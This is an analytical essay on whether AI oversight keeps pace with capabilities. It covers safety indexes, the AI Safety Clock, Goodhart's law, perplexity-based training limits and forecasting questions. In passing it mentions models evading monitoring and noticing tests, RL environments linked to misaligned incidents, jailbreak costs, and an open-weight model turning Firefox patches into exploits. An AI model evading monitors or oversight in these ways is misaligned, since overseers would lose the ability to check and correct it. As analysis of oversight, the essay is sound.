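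A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out, but CAISI, the American testing center, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Its safeguards were much further behind. The nonprofit SaferAI found that it refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks it was given, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

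Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may offer some protection that remains after people download the model. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, although others might undo it by training the models further.

The usable preparation time can be shorter than the delay between models:

preparation time = date an open-weight model matches the ability − date defenders can use the closed model

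Even the first partners to regain access to Mythos 5 lost two weeks of a window that lasted about five months when the Commerce Department suspended the model in June. Organizations took an average of 43 days to fix a known software flaw completely, so most of them could finish urgent repairs within five months. But that is far too little time to write a typical safety regulation or replace old machines that no longer receive patches.

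Even if the gap stays the same, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous. AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held" while open-weight models had become better at hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, according to AISI. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open-weight model for the price of one with the closed model. AISI gave each model the same number of attempts at its short tasks, so the delay may be shorter than four months for an attacker with a fixed budget.

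## Can the measures be combined into one figure and used to forecast?

Measures of safety and oversight give mixed results, so some organizations combine them. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades AI companies on their safety practices. IMD, a Swiss business school, sets a clock to show how close the world is to dangerous, uncontrolled AI. Others state how many years safety and oversight lag behind capabilities, but no one has published a calculation for the figures in circulation. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders instead suggested agreeing on one measure of capability and stopping at set points until oversight catches up.

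### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known composite. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0, F is 0), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the domain scores.

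| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

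Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Averaging lets Anthropic's B+ for information sharing make up for its D+ in this domain. Someone who expects a disaster to result from a company's weakest area would use each company's lowest grade instead, and no company would get more than a D+.

All five companies that answered the survey rank above the four that didn't. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering gives reviewers more to give credit for. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies say, and has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

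The order of the top three companies is fairly solid. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so almost any choice of weights would leave them in the same order. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba isn't meaningful.

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Both are among the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, the two together would make up a thirtieth of the overall score,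 or at most 0.14 points, which is far too little to explain the gap between Anthropic's and Mistral's scores. Outside reviewers also set the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence they used. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score.

### Does a steady C+ mean no progress?

The institute has published four editions since late 2024.

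| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | 42 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The rise between the first two editions is hard to interpret because the institute replaced many of the indicators. The last two editions are easier to compare because most of the reviewers stayed the same and the institute kept all 35 indicators from December, adding two, on safety incidents and military use.

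OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by only 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. One reviewer lowering one domain grade could account for the whole drop. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from B to C, the domain average falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04.

Anthropic's steady grade can support opposite conclusions. Reviewers are supposed to grade against absolute standards, not rank companies against each other. If those standards stayed fixed, Anthropic's practices were about as good in July as in December while its models became much more capable, so safety was falling behind. But if reviewers expected more of a company with more dangerous models, Anthropic's practices improved about as fast as the demands on them.

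The reviewers' findings don't show whether the grading standard changed. Five companies, including Anthropic, published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which should have raised their grades under a fixed standard. But four, also including Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels, which should have lowered their grades. The institute could find out by asking its reviewers to grade the December 2025 evidence again, mixed in with the new evidence. If the old evidence got lower grades than it did originally, the standard would have risen. Exam boards do something similar when they reuse old questions to check whether a new test is harder.

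### The AI Safety Clock

IMD modeled its *AI Safety Clock* on the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists created in 1947 to warn of nuclear war. Midnight is the point at which AI acting without human oversight could become dangerous for humanity. IMD started the clock in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. A year later it had reached 20 minutes, after a four-minute jump that IMD (2025) called the largest so far. In March 2026 it moved to 18 minutes.

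To set the clock, IMD's researchers follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. They look at laws and company policies, and at how sophisticated AI is, how independently it works and how much it can do in the physical world. They then add their own research and expert opinions. IMD gives no formula or weights, so an outsider with the same information couldn't work out the time.

A minute on the clock also doesn't represent a fixed amount of risk. The clock moved nine minutes in its first year and two in the next six months, a drop from nine minutes a year to four. Yet IMD (2026) described model releases in those six months as relentless, said that AI agents had become mainstream, and found American and European regulation moving in opposite directions. The clock probably slowed because a clock with 18 minutes left can't keep moving nine minutes a year for long, not because risk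 was growing less than half as fast. IMD presents the clock as a way to start discussions, not as a forecast, and that is a reasonable use. It can't show whether oversight is keeping pace, because it combines capability and regulation in a single reading and nobody can separate the two afterward.

### How weights decide the trend

Publishing the weights would let readers check a composite, but someone would still have to choose them. Suppose a safety index has three parts, each already a percentage:

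| Measure (invented figures) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models tested before release | 40 | 70 |
| Harmful actions by AI agents that monitors catch | 80 | 60 |
| Incidents contained within a week | 50 | 50 |

With half the weight on testing and a quarter on each of the others, the index rises from 52.5 to 62.5. With 60% of the weight on monitoring and 20% on each of the others, it falls from 66 to 60. If a is the weight on testing and b the weight on monitoring, then:

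change in the index = 30a − 20b

The index rises whenever a is more than two-thirds of b. The data don't show whether two-thirds is the right threshold. That depends on how much harm each measure prevents, which people hoped to learn from the index.

An equally weighted index still depends on the scale chosen for each measure. On the original scale, the index rose from 57 to 60. Suppose every monitor in use catches between 50% and 90% of harmful actions, and someone stretches that range to run from 0 to 100. The monitoring score then falls from 75 to 25, and the equally weighted index falls from 55 to 48. A careful publisher would therefore report how many plausible combinations of weights and scales move the index in the same direction. If nearly all of them do, the trend is worth quoting. Otherwise, the separate measures are more informative than the index.

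### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist advising the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

AI companies that took safety seriously were often the first to write detailed safety frameworks, so a detailed framework was a fair sign of a careful company. If customers and regulators start to rely on a grade that rewards frameworks, a careless company can raise its grade by hiring someone to write one, without changing anything else.

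The AI Safety Index is meant to be a target for companies. The Future of Life Institute wants it to put "reputational pressure" on them, and its website lists ways they could raise their future scores with "relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, do take little effort, but others, such as Anthropic restoring its promise to pause, would take much more. If companies take only the easy steps, their scores will rise faster than their safety. This kind of gaming isn't entirely bad, though, because even a cynical company gives outsiders something to hold it to when it publishes a policy.

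Some measures are easier to game than others. Here they run roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Measure | A cheap way to improve it without improving safety |
|---|---|
| Number of safety papers | Describe existing work as safety research |
| Safety's share of spending | Move product testing into the safety budget |
| Share of models tested | Run a short, easy test on each |
| Time from discovering an incident to reporting it | Look for incidents less carefully |
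| Cost of breaking a model's safeguards | Train the model against the testers' known attacks |

The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is the hardest measure to fake, provided that outsiders do the measuring and change their attacks without warning. Even training against known attacks makes a model a little safer. Combining this measure with ones that are easier to fake loses this advantage, because a company can raise its total by working on the easier ones. The AI Safety Index leaves the weights to reviewers, which makes it harder for companies to find the easiest way to raise their scores, but also harder for readers to know what a change in the score means.

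### Perplexity as a speed limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a simpler yardstick on November 22. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Companies usually report its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

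N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

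The proposal doesn't need a common unit for capability and oversight, because the companies only have to agree on what kind of oversight each capability level requires and then check whether they have it.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that limits loosen as safety methods improve. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

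OpenAI's data show why a limit might soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the company's figures for 13 models, measured on text from its codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gives the right token had been growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%.

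The same data also show that perplexity misses much of the progress in capabilities. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, models learned to reason at length and work as agents. Most of this progress came from later training, especially reinforcement learning.

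### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

Loss doesn't reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

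Loss is also easy to game. A company could stay under the limit at almost no cost by changing how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This is an unusual case of Goodhart's law because companies would want a bad score.

Finally, a limit on pretraining meant to give oversight time to catch up could make models harder to oversee. It would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practice tasks, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

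In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how fast models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress, from the index's recent 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov isn't sure that closed models would behave this way, particularly if companies put all their effort into the kinds of training that remained unrestricted.

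Log-perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, as Davidmanheim describes, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one splits it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second seems much closer to a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

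Kaplan suggests tracking three other things alongside loss: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These wouldn't need to be combined into one figure. If crossing the limit on any one of them meant stopping, nobody would have to choose weights, and a good result on one couldn't cancel a bad result on another. But there would be more unnecessary stops, because each added measure can also trigger one by mistake.

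### What a six-week delay achieves

When the institute finished its Summer 2026 index, companies that endorsed a possible pause did so only on condition that their rivals paused too. Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

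In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic would continue its research and its rivals would keep working without interruption. Counting the delay as six weeks gained for oversight would overstate the gain by a factor of about 17.

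The delay may still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and the estimate of 2 to 3 days leaves out any progress Anthropic's staff make during it. Measuring the full effect on the gap would require Anthropic to say which improvements it made during the delay and how much longer they would have taken without it.

### How good are the forecasts?

Forecasts of AI capability have a poor recent record. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had expected faster progress than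 most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of safety and oversight are much rarer, and nobody seems to have scored them in the same way. Pachocki, for example, expects today's methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. But he gave no numbers or dates, so his forecast can't be shown to be clearly wrong. IMD's list of developments that might move its clock, such as AI agents working across organizations with little supervision, has the same weakness.

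Official timetables are also a kind of forecast, and the EU has already postponed its main duties for high-risk AI by sixteen months. AISI saw some aspects of monitorability decline faster than it had expected. If people generally underestimate capability and overestimate oversight, both errors will make their forecasts of the gap too small. Two cases are far too few to establish this, which is a good reason to start collecting forecasts that can be scored against outcomes.

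### Two sample questions

A useful question names its sources, its dates and the rule for deciding the answer. The first example measures evaluation coverage:

*Of the models that reach the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2027, what share will an outside organization have tested for dangerous abilities before release?*

The question covers every model released in 2027 that set a new high by scoring above all earlier models, based on the scores Epoch AI shows on January 31, 2028. A model passes if an organization other than its developer published results on biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research by the day of the model's release, and stated that it had access to the model for at least ten business days. Results that appear only in the developer's own documents don't count. The question is void if fewer than four models set a new high.

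If a new model takes the lead every 45 days, as in early 2026, about eight models will qualify, and each will change the share by about 12 percentage points. A small drop would therefore mean little. Testing would be falling behind if the 2027 share were at least 25 points lower than the 2026 share under the same rules.

The second question concerns the strength of safeguards:

*On December 31, 2027, will it cost less than $1,000 to find a universal jailbreak for hacking in any closed model at least as capable as Claude Fable 5?*

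The answer is yes if FAR.AI's public leaderboard shows such a cost, by its current definition of a universal jailbreak, for a model whose weights are not public and that scores at least as high as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index that day. The question is void if FAR.AI has stopped publishing costs, has changed the definition or lists fewer than four such models.

A "yes" would count as falling behind, whether the cause was a careless new competitor or cheaper computing for attackers. FAR.AI estimated in 2026 that breaking Fable 5 itself would cost more than $14,000, so a "yes" would mean attackers could get equal or greater general capability for less than a fourteenth of that price. A "no" would be weaker evidence, because the question leaves out open-weight models. The question fixes a level of capability as well as a date, so a forecaster who misjudges the speed of AI progress can still be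 right about the safeguards.
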